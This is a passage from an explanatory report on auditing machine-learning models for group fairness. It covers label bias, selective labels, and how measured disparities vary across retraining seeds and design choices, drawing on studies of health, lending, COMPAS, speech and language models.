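Which model is most accurate depends on whether the developer wants to find the costliest patients or the sickest. The model trained on total costs is best at finding the costliest, and it selects the fewest Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions, which is best at finding the sickest, selects almost twice as many.

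The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. The maker and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost. Under the original label, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and the new label cut this excess by 84%. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that auditors should examine who chose the target and why, because auditors who take the target for granted can approve a system with the wrong goal.

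Label bias can also make a model better at predicting the label, such as arrest, but worse at predicting the outcome it stands for, such as crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes lead to the same arrest record there. If the neighbourhood has little effect on people's behaviour, that person is also less likely to commit another crime, but more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrests and worsens its predictions of crime.

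Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general rule, under certain technical conditions. Developers should leave out a piece of information if, among otherwise similar people, it goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. If the errors in the label are only random noise, more information generally helps.

They tested the idea on synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released, using two models that both predicted costs. The complex model used 150 pieces of information, including past costs and demographics, and the simple one used 128, all about current health. However many places the programme had, the simple model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. A developer choosing the better predictor of costs would normally have picked the complex model.

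### Outcomes that nobody sees

For some people, the records contain no outcome. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. In this problem, called selective labels, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias, which arises because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test.

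D'Amour ran into the problem when he advised a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. If an officer had approved someone whom the model would have refused, D'Amour could check whether that person had repaid. But he couldn't check the model's decision to approve someone whom an officer had refused, because that person had received no loan to repay.

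Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the model would approve 100 of those whom the officers refused. If all 100 would have repaid, the model made 100 more correct decisions about them than the officers did, and if all would have defaulted, it made 100 fewer. The difference in accuracy between the model and the officers could therefore lie anywhere within a 20-percentage-point range. When two candidate models are compared, only the refused applicants on whom they disagree make the result uncertain, but a few dozen of these could easily reverse a ranking that depends on 10 people in 10,000.

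Missing outcomes can also hide a disparity. Say that 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay, and that loan officers approve 90 of them in group A but only the 50 with the strongest records in group B. The lender then tests a new model:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers whom officers approved | 90 | 50 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 85 | 47 |
| Good borrowers whom officers refused | 10 | 50 |
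| Of these, approved by the model | 5 | 10 |
| True positive rate in the lender's records | 94% | 94% |
| True positive rate among all good borrowers | 90% | 57% |

An auditor with only the lender's records would find no disparity, when the real one is 33 points, because the officers had already removed most of the people in group B whom the model treats badly. Real credit data have a similar problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research that found that testing a model only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

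Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, so they avoid this difficulty. An auditor can still compare them, but can't be sure how accurate the model is. This matters in court, where researchers usually judge an alternative model by both its selection rates and its accuracy, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains.

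In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that conclusions about whether a less discriminatory alternative exists may be wrong for the same reason. But in some cases they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups, without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They also provide statistical tests that rely on stronger assumptions. Coston and colleagues (2021) have a method for studying near-best models when outcomes are missing.

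### Comparing more models doesn't reveal a shared label error

An auditor who distrusts the top-ranked model can compare it with others, but if the labels are wrong, every model in the comparison may share the same error.

Imagine a hospital with two groups of 1,000 patients, where 100 people in each group have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 in group A but only 70 in group B, and the records list the other 30 as healthy. Measured against these records, a model that flags exactly the diagnosed patients would have 100% accuracy and a 100% true positive rate in both groups. An auditor would find no disparity, although the model misses 30% of the sick people in group B.

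A model that correctly flagged all 200 sick people would score only 98.5%, because 30 of its correct answers would be false positives according to the records. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it would not be near-best. The developer could train a thousand models with new random seeds, and every near-best one would miss at least 10 of the 30 undiagnosed patients. An auditor who saw these models agree might take that as evidence that the hospital has no problem.

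In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues created such errors on purpose in seven datasets. In some experiments, they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They found that biased labels were a more serious threat to fairness than underrepresentation. They could see the damage because they had kept the original labels for testing, but a hospital's or lender's own test data usually contain the same errors as its training data.

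An auditor therefore needs information outside those labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) explains that the data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the labels with other health outcomes, checking some records in more detail, or running a dedicated study. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay.

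## How much the measured disparity changes among equally accurate models

Retraining a model can show how much of a disparity is due to chance, though it can't correct a biased label. Suppose a lender trains the same kind of model on the same data ten times. If the gap between groups A and B is always about 18 points, it comes from the data or the design. If the gap is 5 points in one run and 18 in another, the audit result depends heavily on which run the auditor gets.

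### How to measure the spread

The auditor, or the developer on the auditor's behalf, first fixes the training recipe: the training data, input features, model type, model settings, and rule for choosing the threshold. Four steps remain after that.

1. Train the model several times, changing only the random seed.
2. Set aside any run whose accuracy falls outside the tolerance, because it is not near-best.
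3. Compute the disparity of each remaining run on the same test data.
4. Report the number of runs and the mean, standard deviation and range of the disparity.

The number of runs matters because adding runs can only widen the range.

Suppose the lender's Models 1 and 2 are two of ten such runs, and the gaps in the true positive rate are 18.3, 5.0, 11.7, 9.2, 14.2, 13.3, 10.0, 10.8, 12.5 and 11.7 points. The gaps range from 5.0 to 18.3 points, with a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 3.5.

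This spread has two possible sources. The ten models may really treat the two groups differently, or they may treat future applicants in much the same way and differ only on a few people in a small test sample. The lender's sample has 60 people in group A who repaid and 40 in group B. Say that 6 of the 60 and 4 of the 40 are borderline, so that each gets approved in half of the runs, and everyone else gets the same decision every time. If each borderline decision were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of the gap would be

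√(6 × 0.25 / 60² + 4 × 0.25 / 40²) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

That is nearly all of the 3.5 points the lender observed. The difference between Models 1 and 2 could then be due to chance in how a few borderline borrowers were classified, and the lender would need more test data to know whether Model 2 is fairer. With a hundred times as many borrowers and the same share of borderline cases, coin tosses would produce a spread of only 0.3 points. A gap well above that would reflect a real difference between the models.

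Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, gives a general version of this calculation for error rates. On average, the variance between runs on a test set overstates the variance in their true error rates, so Jordan subtracts the part that independent flips would cause:

true variance ≈ variance between runs − (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here n is the number of test cases and pᵢ is the share of runs that get case i wrong. The exact formula also multiplies the result by n/(n − 1). For a gap in true positive rates, an auditor can subtract a term like this for each group, counting only the people whose true label is positive.

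The correction can be large. Jordan trained a small image-recognition network 60,000 times. The standard deviation of its accuracy on the test images was about 0.15 percentage points before the correction and 0.033 after it. The network that scored highest on one half of the test images was not above average on the other half. But Jordan measured overall accuracy, and a gap between groups can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

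An auditor should report the spread between runs separately from the sampling error. For Model 1, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points because the test includes so few borrowers, and retraining the model wouldn't reduce it.

### Chest X-rays and faces

Forde and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in 2021. They trained 50 copies of CheXNet, a network for detecting 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. Every run used the same settings and the same starting weights, pretrained on ordinary photographs, so the models differed only in the order in which they saw the X-rays. For each model and abnormality, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 score on the training data. They compared the true positive rates for men and women in the test data, using only abnormalities with more than 50 test cases for each sex.

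The AUC hardly changed between runs. Its widest range was 0.0227, for masses. The gap between the sexes changed much more, and for one abnormality it varied by 22.58 percentage points across the 50 models. The largest gap was 28.92 points. AUC would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer one model over another, but an auditor could have reached very different conclusions depending on which model ranked first.

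The contrast is a little exaggerated, however, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, whereas the true positive rate does, and each model had its own threshold. Comparing changes in the gap with changes in the overall true positive rate would have been more informative. The small number of cases may also have widened the range. With 51 cases per sex, detecting one more case moves a rate by about 2 points, so if the widest range belonged to a rare abnormality, changes in individual cases could explain much of it. Even so, auditors often have test sets of this size, and an auditor with only one of the 50 models could not have seen how unstable its gap was.

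Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found a similar contrast among 65 networks that classified faces as male or female. Overall accuracy ranged only from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those last two figures match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so if the test set had only 52 images of older Asian people, the whole range is a difference of five correct answers. For Asian people of all ages, changing the seed affected accuracy more than changing the network's design or training settings did.

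The threshold may be a common source of these swings. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 133 models of X-rays, skin images and eye images. None of the 117 chest X-ray models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either of the two hospitals that recorded patients' race. The gaps in error rates arose when the researchers applied the same threshold to every group. The models differed in design as well as by chance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new seed. But it suggests that when a gap swings between runs, an auditor should check whether the models rank people differently or only place the threshold differently.

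### Why retraining changes the gap

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effects of two things that the seed controls, a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained a small network to predict from US survey data whether people had a high income, and measured the average of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates. They changed only the starting weights in one set of 50 runs and only the data order in another 50.

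The data order affected the gap far more than the starting weights did. The researchers tracked the gap after each epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. Runs with the same data order but different starting weights had gaps that rose and fell almost in unison, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 for runs that shared starting weights but not a data order. The results were similar for predicting employment and for detecting smiles in photographs.

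A network adjusts its weights after every small batch of training examples, so the latest batches strongly influence the finished model. This matters most for people who are rare in the data. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the income data, and their predictions were almost twice as likely to change late in training as those of any other group. To test the explanation, the researchers trained 1,000 versions of the network with different training histories a little further on the same batches, and their gaps became more and more alike. The researchers could also raise or lower the accuracy for women with high incomes by changing which examples came last, with little effect on overall accuracy. This is good evidence that the runs really differ, since the order of the training data wouldn't affect noise in the test data so predictably.

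Data order may not be the main cause everywhere. Jordan found that a tiny change in the starting weights can change as many of an image network's predictions as a new seed does. Jordan counted changed predictions on individual images, while Ganesh and colleagues measured gaps between groups, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. An auditor can avoid having to settle the question by varying everything the seed controls.

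Because the last batches influence the gap, a developer may also be able to estimate the spread with less computation. Instead of training 50 networks, they can save one network after each of its last 50 epochs and measure the gap each time. Ganesh and colleagues compared the gaps from 200 separate runs with those from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run, and the two distributions were nearly identical. The shortcut probably works less well when the developer gradually reduces the size of the network's adjustments towards the end of training, which is common, because the last saved versions will then barely differ.

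### People whose decisions flip between runs

Group figures can stay steady while the decisions about many individuals change. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this with "self-consistency", the probability that two models from the same training process make the same prediction about a person. If B models vote on someone, and B₁ predict "yes" and B₀ predict "no", then

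self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A person who gets the same prediction from every model scores 1. If 80 of 100 models predict yes, the score is 0.68. If the models split evenly, the score is about 0.5, and a model picked at random is equally likely to predict yes or no for that person.

The researchers trained 101 random forests to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. Each was trained on a new random sample of the training records, so the models differ by more than the random seed. About half of the defendants in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one around 0.5. The average differences in error rates between racial groups were still small.

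Cooper and colleagues repeated the exercise on several datasets that fairness researchers often use. For COMPAS, they studied models trained on the data, not the commercial tool's scores. In most of the datasets, the gaps nearly disappeared once they combined many models and withheld predictions about the people on whom the models disagreed. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported in these datasets came from looking at only a few models. This is a good reason to be sceptical of a large gap reported from one training run. It matters less for an audit of a deployed model, because the audit is concerned with that model's own gap.

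Arbitrary decisions can also affect some groups more than others. In a dataset on income, the models were less consistent about men than about women. The error rate was close to 40% for people whose self-consistency was below 0.75, compared with 17% for all the test data. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a model should make no prediction about such people and leave the decision to another process.

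In *Same Model, Different People*, retraining a small neural network on the same data with one new seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions.

### A speech model trained six times

The most detailed recent evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (September 2026) further trained parts of an existing speech model on 460 hours of recorded English. They did this six times, changing only the random seed, and then measured the word error rate (roughly the share of words the model gets wrong) for different groups of speakers.

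The six models' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on test recordings similar to the training data. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the first set did worst.

The usual margin of error would not have revealed this variation either. On a separate dataset with recorded ethnicity, the models made the most errors on Black speakers. The error rate for this group varied by 4.68 points across the six models, whereas the 95% interval for a single model was only 1.76 points wide. In another test, expanding a set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the margin of error for the accent gap nine times narrower but hardly changed the spread between seeds. Chance differences like the coin tosses in the lender example would have largely cancelled out in the larger sample, so these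 models must really differ. However, most of the spread in the accent gap accompanied changes in overall accuracy on accented speech, so it is weaker evidence about fairness in particular.

For ethnicity, the researchers used a "normalised gap": the worst group's error rate minus the best group's, divided by the overall error rate. If the rates are 20%, 10% and 14%, the normalised gap is 0.71. Its standard deviation across the six seeds was 0.108. The difference between two single runs varies more than either run does, so to exceed ordinary seed variation, two models' normalised gaps must differ by more than

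1.96 × √2 × 0.108 = 0.30.

At an overall error rate of 14%, that is a difference of about 4 percentage points. If a developer trains two speech models once each and measures normalised gaps of 0.71 and 0.50, the comparison doesn't show that the second design is fairer.

Ginjala and colleagues also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression accounted for about 90% and the seed for less than 10%. They had decided beforehand to keep ethnicity as their main measure only if the seed affected it clearly more than compression did, so ethnicity is not a typical case.

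The seed mattered less with 960 hours of more varied training data, where it had a larger effect than compression on 6 of 30 fairness measures, down from 23 with 460 hours. But the threshold for comparing two single runs on the ethnicity gap fell only from 0.30 to 0.28, and the earlier increase from 100 to 460 hours had widened the spread.

### Models that generate text

Studies of language models have found less variation in overall scores. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small language model, that differed only in their seed. It measured how often each version preferred a sentence expressing a stereotype to one expressing the opposite, which is a measure of stereotyping rather than of disparity in decisions about people. The overall scores had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points on the two tests.

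Scores for individual categories varied more. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged by 19.44 points across the ten seeds, compared with 3.94 points for all categories combined on the same test. This is probably partly because the category is small. A range of 19.44 points would correspond to 14 questions out of 72, so a modest number of flips can change the score substantially.

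van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, had trained most of these models and take a similar view of their own results on gender bias. They think the large variation in those scores reflects small or badly written tests more than real differences between the models. They also found that two of the ten 410M models had unstable training and unusual accuracy, which shows why an auditor should check accuracy before including a run. Even where overall accuracy was steady, the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

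Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 ways of choosing the training data, using larger models and one seed for each. The same quality filter raised the overall stereotype score by 3.70 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Both changes are smaller than the 3.94-point range that seeds alone produced in the smaller model. The filter may have had a real effect, but showing it would take several seeds per dataset.

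The choice of training data sometimes affects measured bias much more than the seed does. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) further trained a Llama model on each of two datasets, using three seeds per dataset. The measured change in bias averaged 0.270 for one dataset and −0.112 for the other, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.013 and 0.024. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, but the difference between the datasets was about 16 times the larger standard deviation.

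*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the ratio of outcomes for Black and White users barely changed when finished models generated answers with three different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.002 for one model and 0.015 for another. These seeds did not affect training, so a newly trained version of the same model might still have a different ratio.

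### Changing the design and the evaluation

Changing only the seed gives the smallest set of alternative models. Developers also make many choices about data and settings, and auditors choose how to compute the disparity. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) examined both kinds of choice in *One Model Many Scores* using a "multiverse analysis", a method from psychology in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and look at all the results.

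Their models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. The researchers varied nine design decisions, such as which features to leave out, how to group ages and incomes, which of four types of model to use, and where to put the threshold. With two to five options for each decision, there were 61,440 combinations. For each combination, they measured the gap between racial groups in true positive rates and in false positive rates, and used the larger gap as the fairness score. The scores covered the whole possible range, from 0 (no gap) to 1.

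Two decisions mattered far more than the rest:

| Decision | Share of the variation in the fairness score |
|---|---|
| How to divide the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| The combination of that division and the threshold | 31.3% |
| The threshold alone | 8.1% |
| Any other decision or combination | 0.8% at most |

The researchers split the data either purely at random or so that both parts had the same mix of outcomes, of races, or of both. For the threshold, they either used 0.5 or treated only the lowest 10% or 25% of scores as uninsured. The type of model, which developers usually think about much more carefully, made little difference by itself. Repeating the whole analysis with five seeds gave very similar results.

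Simson and colleagues were surprised that how the data was divided mattered so much. Tiny groups are a likely reason. The fairness score is the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group was about 0.01% of the data. If the test set contains only two or three people from a group, its true positive rate can easily be 0% or 100%, and a different division puts different people in the test set. This would also explain why the scores reached both ends of the scale. Accuracy ran from 42% to 72%, so the full range of fairness scores overstates how much near-best models differ. But accuracy and the fairness score were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.19).

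The researchers then tested each finished model in 28 ways. They compared White people either with everyone else combined or with each group separately, included or left out the smallest groups, and used either all the test data or only part of it, such as people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the method, even though the model's predictions stayed the same. An auditor should therefore choose the groups, the test population and the measure before seeing any results.

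Finding out which decisions matter doesn't require training all 61,440 models. Simson and colleagues analysed random samples of 1% of the combinations, or about 600 models, and identified the most important decisions almost perfectly. Their rankings of the minor decisions were much less accurate.

### How many runs an audit needs

A few runs can reveal that a disparity is unstable, but only roughly how unstable. The table shows what an auditor can learn from different numbers of runs. The middle column applies if the disparities roughly follow a bell curve.

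| Number of runs | Plausible true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) | Chance that the next run falls outside the range so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 4% |

Ten runs are a sensible minimum when training takes little compute, and 20 are noticeably better. With six runs, the speech study's threshold of 0.30 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Ginjala and colleagues describe their estimates as "accurate only to an order of magnitude".

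Comparing two training recipes may take more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d when the standard deviation between seeds is σ, an auditor needs about 15.7 × (σ/d)² runs of each recipe. If the lender wants to detect a 5-point difference and σ is 3.5 points, the auditor needs eight runs of each. Unstable measures require many more. Ginjala and colleagues also looked at the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates. To detect a difference of 0.5 in this ratio, they would need five seeds per model for ethnicity but 94 for accent, which they describe as "more than anyone will train".

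The measured disparity should vary little when the training method is stable. Logistic regression, for example, normally has a single best solution, and the random seed affects only how training reaches it. McConvey and colleagues, in *Fairness Theatre*, used a logistic regression to adjust predictions about college students and repeated the procedure with 20 seeds. The figures for each gender and for domestic and international students did not change. The only measurable change was for 778 students of unknown age, whose false positive rate moved by at most half a percentage point, so one run would have been enough.

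A stable result can still be very uncertain. The same test data included 42 students of unknown gender. Their true positive rate was 66.7% with every seed, but the 95% interval was 44% to 88% because there were so few of them. Retraining on the same records also doesn't show what would happen with new ones. An auditor can estimate this by resampling the training data, as Cooper and colleagues did.

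Large groups reduce the variation in both training and testing. In training, a network has more examples to learn from, so its predictions for the group are less likely to depend on the last few batches. In testing, each changed prediction has less effect on the group's rate. The variation is also smaller when the people in the test resemble those in the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks to recognise photographs, and the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The speech models also agreed closely on familiar recordings and much less on others. An auditor should therefore expect more variation when a developer uses a model on a new population.

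One run is also enough when the disparity is far from any value that would change the conclusion. If a regulator allows a gap of 3 points, all ten of the lender's runs fail, so auditing any one of them gives the right answer. If the limit is 10 points, only seven fail, so a single run could easily mislead. In the study of healthy ageing, the gap in true positive rates between Black and White participants was 47 points. That is twice the widest range across the 50 chest X-ray models, so a new seed would be unlikely to close the gap.

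An audit of a deployed model needs no retraining. If the question is about the training method and the developer can train only once, the auditor should state that the result comes from one run. Using a margin from another study is risky. Even within the speech study, the number of seeds needed to detect the same difference in the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one when the researchers roughly doubled the training data.

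## Building the set of models to compare

Retraining with new random seeds shows how much a gap depends on chance, but the retrained models all use the same data, features and design. An auditor needs a wider set of models to find out whether a lender could have avoided the gap. Otherwise, the auditor may conclude that no fairer model exists when the lender could have built one by, for example, switching to another type of model.

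The auditor has to decide which model to compare the others with, how much less accurate an alternative may be, what may differ between the models, and whether the search for alternatives may use people's group membership.

### The reference model and the tolerance

Whether a model counts as near-best depends on the reference model it is compared with. If the question is whether the lender could have avoided the gap, the reference should be the deployed model. A researcher who wants to know how fair an accurate model can be should use the most accurate model available as the reference.

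The choice of reference model can change which models count as near-best. Suppose the lender uses Model 1, which is 80% accurate, and an auditor trains a model that is 82% accurate. With a tolerance of one percentage point and Model 1 as the reference, Model 2 counts as near-best because it is as accurate as Model 1. With the auditor's model as the reference, the cut-off rises to 81%, which excludes both Model 1 and Model 2. If the deployed model is weak, it is easy to find alternatives that are both fairer and more accurate, but they may show only that the lender built a poor model.

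The tolerance needs a clear unit. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) defines it as a percentage of the reference model's loss, which is its average penalty for wrong predictions. If the loss is the error rate and the reference model is wrong 20% of the time, a tolerance of 1% allows an error rate of up to 20.2%, while a tolerance of one percentage point allows up to 21%. A larger tolerance lets in more models, but how much accuracy a lender should have to give up is partly a legal question.

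### What may vary between the models

Changing only the random seed is the easiest way to get more models. The developer reruns existing code, and each new model is as simple to deploy as the old one. Resampling the training records for each model, as Cooper and colleagues did, is also easy.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* tested both on Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained 10,000 models with each method. They drew 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between men and women, and measured it on new data. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100. "Utility" is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate.

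| Type of model | What varied | Change in the gap (points) | Change in utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 | +1.3 |

Changing the seed helped least. Resampling helped the decision tree most, probably because a single tree can change a lot when its data change, while a random forest averages many trees. Neither method made a significant difference on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants where the gap was already very small.

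Varying the model's settings takes more computing, and the developer has to discard any that make it inaccurate. The settings should include the threshold, which mattered much more than the type of model in the health insurance study by Simson and colleagues.

On other tasks, the type of model matters a lot. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* distinguishes a "vertical" search, which tunes one type of model, from a "horizontal" search, which compares several types. It recommends the horizontal search as a simple option for organisations with few resources. Results in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* show how much a horizontal search can achieve. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained 225,000 models of each type on each of three datasets and measured the gap in selection rates between White people and everyone else. Each cell gives the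 average gap in points and then the average accuracy.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.8, 82.4% | 6.0, 81.8% | 10.9, 82.1% |
| Folktables (employment in Alabama) | 7.3, 78.0% | 3.2, 81.0% | 6.3, 80.8% |
| HMDA (mortgages in New York) | 30.0, 73.4% | 19.2, 74.8% | 19.4, 78.0% |

On the mortgage data, boosted trees were more accurate than logistic regression, and their gap was 10.6 points smaller. The standard deviation of the gap among the logistic regressions was only 2.1 points, so a lender that kept retraining its logistic regression would very rarely have found a gap as small as the boosted trees' average. But boosted trees had the largest gap on the Adult dataset, so the auditor can't know in advance which type of model will be fairest. The auditor should also compare overall selection rates, because a model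 that approves hardly anyone will have a small gap almost automatically.

Changing the features can be the most expensive option if the lender has to collect new information. Removing a feature costs little, and the most obvious one to try removing is group membership.

### Whether the search may use group membership

A developer can use group membership as an input to the model, as a guide during training, or only to measure disparities between groups in finished models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* notes that legal scholars disagree about how far developers may use protected characteristics to reduce disparities. How the developer uses group membership also limits which models the search can find.

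Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that leaving group membership out of a model's inputs is often worth trying, especially with logistic regression. Many developers assume instead that leaving it out does little for fairness, because other features can reveal it, and that giving the model more information makes it more accurate for everyone.

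A logistic regression multiplies each of a person's features by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability, with a total of 0 becoming 50%. If group membership is one of the features, the model changes the total of everyone in the disadvantaged group by the same amount. Suppose it subtracts 0.4. Someone whose total would have been 0.2 then has −0.2, so their predicted chance of repaying falls from 55% to 45%, and a lender with a threshold of 50% refuses the loan. Someone whose total would have been 2.0 falls from 88% to 83% and still gets the loan. The subtraction changes the probability most for people close to the threshold, where the lender's decision is easiest to reverse.

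Even accurate probabilities can lead to a larger gap in decisions than in outcomes. If everyone in group A had a 60% chance of repaying and everyone in group B had a 40% chance, the repayment rates would differ by 20 points. But a lender with a 50% threshold would approve all of group A and none of group B.

Höltgen and Oliver report that leaving out the protected characteristic made models fairer on several datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. They found the same for a real model that assigned unemployed people to job training. They don't claim that this alone makes a model fair. But training a model without the characteristic takes only one more run, so the auditor has little reason not to add one to the set.

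The developer can also use group membership to guide the search without making it an input, by training models on only the permitted features but rewarding them during training for having a smaller gap. If this is not allowed, the developer has to train models for accuracy alone, measure their gaps afterwards and hope that one of them is fairer.

### Computing the range of disparities

A hundred models trained for accuracy may all have similar gaps, even if a near-best model with a much smaller gap exists. Coston and colleagues therefore don't sample models. They compute the smallest and largest disparity that any near-best model of a chosen type can have, by solving

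minimise disparity(f), subject to loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(reference model)

where f is a model and δ is the tolerance. Most methods for training fair models work the other way round. They fix a limit on the disparity and look for the most accurate model within it. Coston and colleagues point out that a lender may find it hard to say what difference in risk scores is acceptable, but can easily name an acceptable default rate.

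The auditor needs to know only the reference model's average loss, not its individual predictions. The method works as follows:

1. Combine the two goals into one score, disparity + λ × (loss − limit), in which λ sets how heavily the score penalises lost accuracy.
2. Train the model that minimises this score. Each person's record gets a weight that reflects how a prediction about them affects both the disparity and the loss, so ordinary training software can do this.
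3. Raise λ if the model's loss is over the limit, and lower it if there is room to spare.
4. Repeat until the results settle down.

Running the procedure again with the sign of the disparity reversed gives the largest disparity. The solution is usually a mixture of models, which Coston and colleagues reduce to at most two. A random draw decides which model scores each person, so two identical people could get different scores. A lender might find this hard to defend to applicants.

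Coston and colleagues used the method to audit COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They compared it with logistic regressions that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and whose loss was at most 1% higher than that of COMPAS. They used race to search for these models, but not as an input to them. The table shows how many points higher the average risk score was for Black defendants than for White defendants, on a scale from 0 to 100.

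| Defendants compared | Smallest gap among near-best models | Largest gap among near-best models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Those who reoffended | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any of the alternatives on all three measures. Some of the alternatives gave Black defendants lower scores on average, so a suitable mixture of two models would have no gap in the first row. With the minimum at −6 and the maximum at 12, that mixture would use the model at −6 for two-thirds of defendants and the model at 12 for the other third.

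COMPAS can lie outside the range because the range covers only logistic regressions with two features, whereas COMPAS uses up to 137, and Coston and colleagues had no access to the data behind it. This matters for the last two rows, where no alternative removes the gap, but not for someone who wants to know whether a fairer alternative existed. Coston and colleagues conclude that any model about as accurate as COMPAS would have a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, but their evidence doesn't show this, since a different type of model, or one with more features, might do better. The table also compares average scores, whereas the gap in yes-or-no decisions depends on the threshold. Finally, the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

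Coston and colleagues deal with selective labels in lending by estimating every applicant's risk of default from data on those who got loans, and using the estimates in place of the missing outcomes. This works only if the lender based its decisions on information in the records. They tested the method on 7,414 personal loan applications from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, simulating the outcomes so that they could check the results. They found models with about the same AUC as the reference models but a smaller gap between applicants from disadvantaged areas and other applicants. When they tested the models only on applicants who had received loans, the gaps looked smaller than they were.

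### Finding the fairest possible decisions

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* looks for the fairest possible set of decisions about a given group of people, whether or not any single trained model would make them.

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, p. Approving the applicant is right with probability p, and refusing with probability 1 − p. The most accurate rule approves everyone whose p is above 0.5. Reversing one of its decisions lowers the probability that the decision is right by |2p − 1|, the difference between p and 1 − p, so overall accuracy across N applicants falls by |2p − 1|/N.

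Here is an invented case with ten applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% | 80%, 60%, 45%, 40%, 20% |
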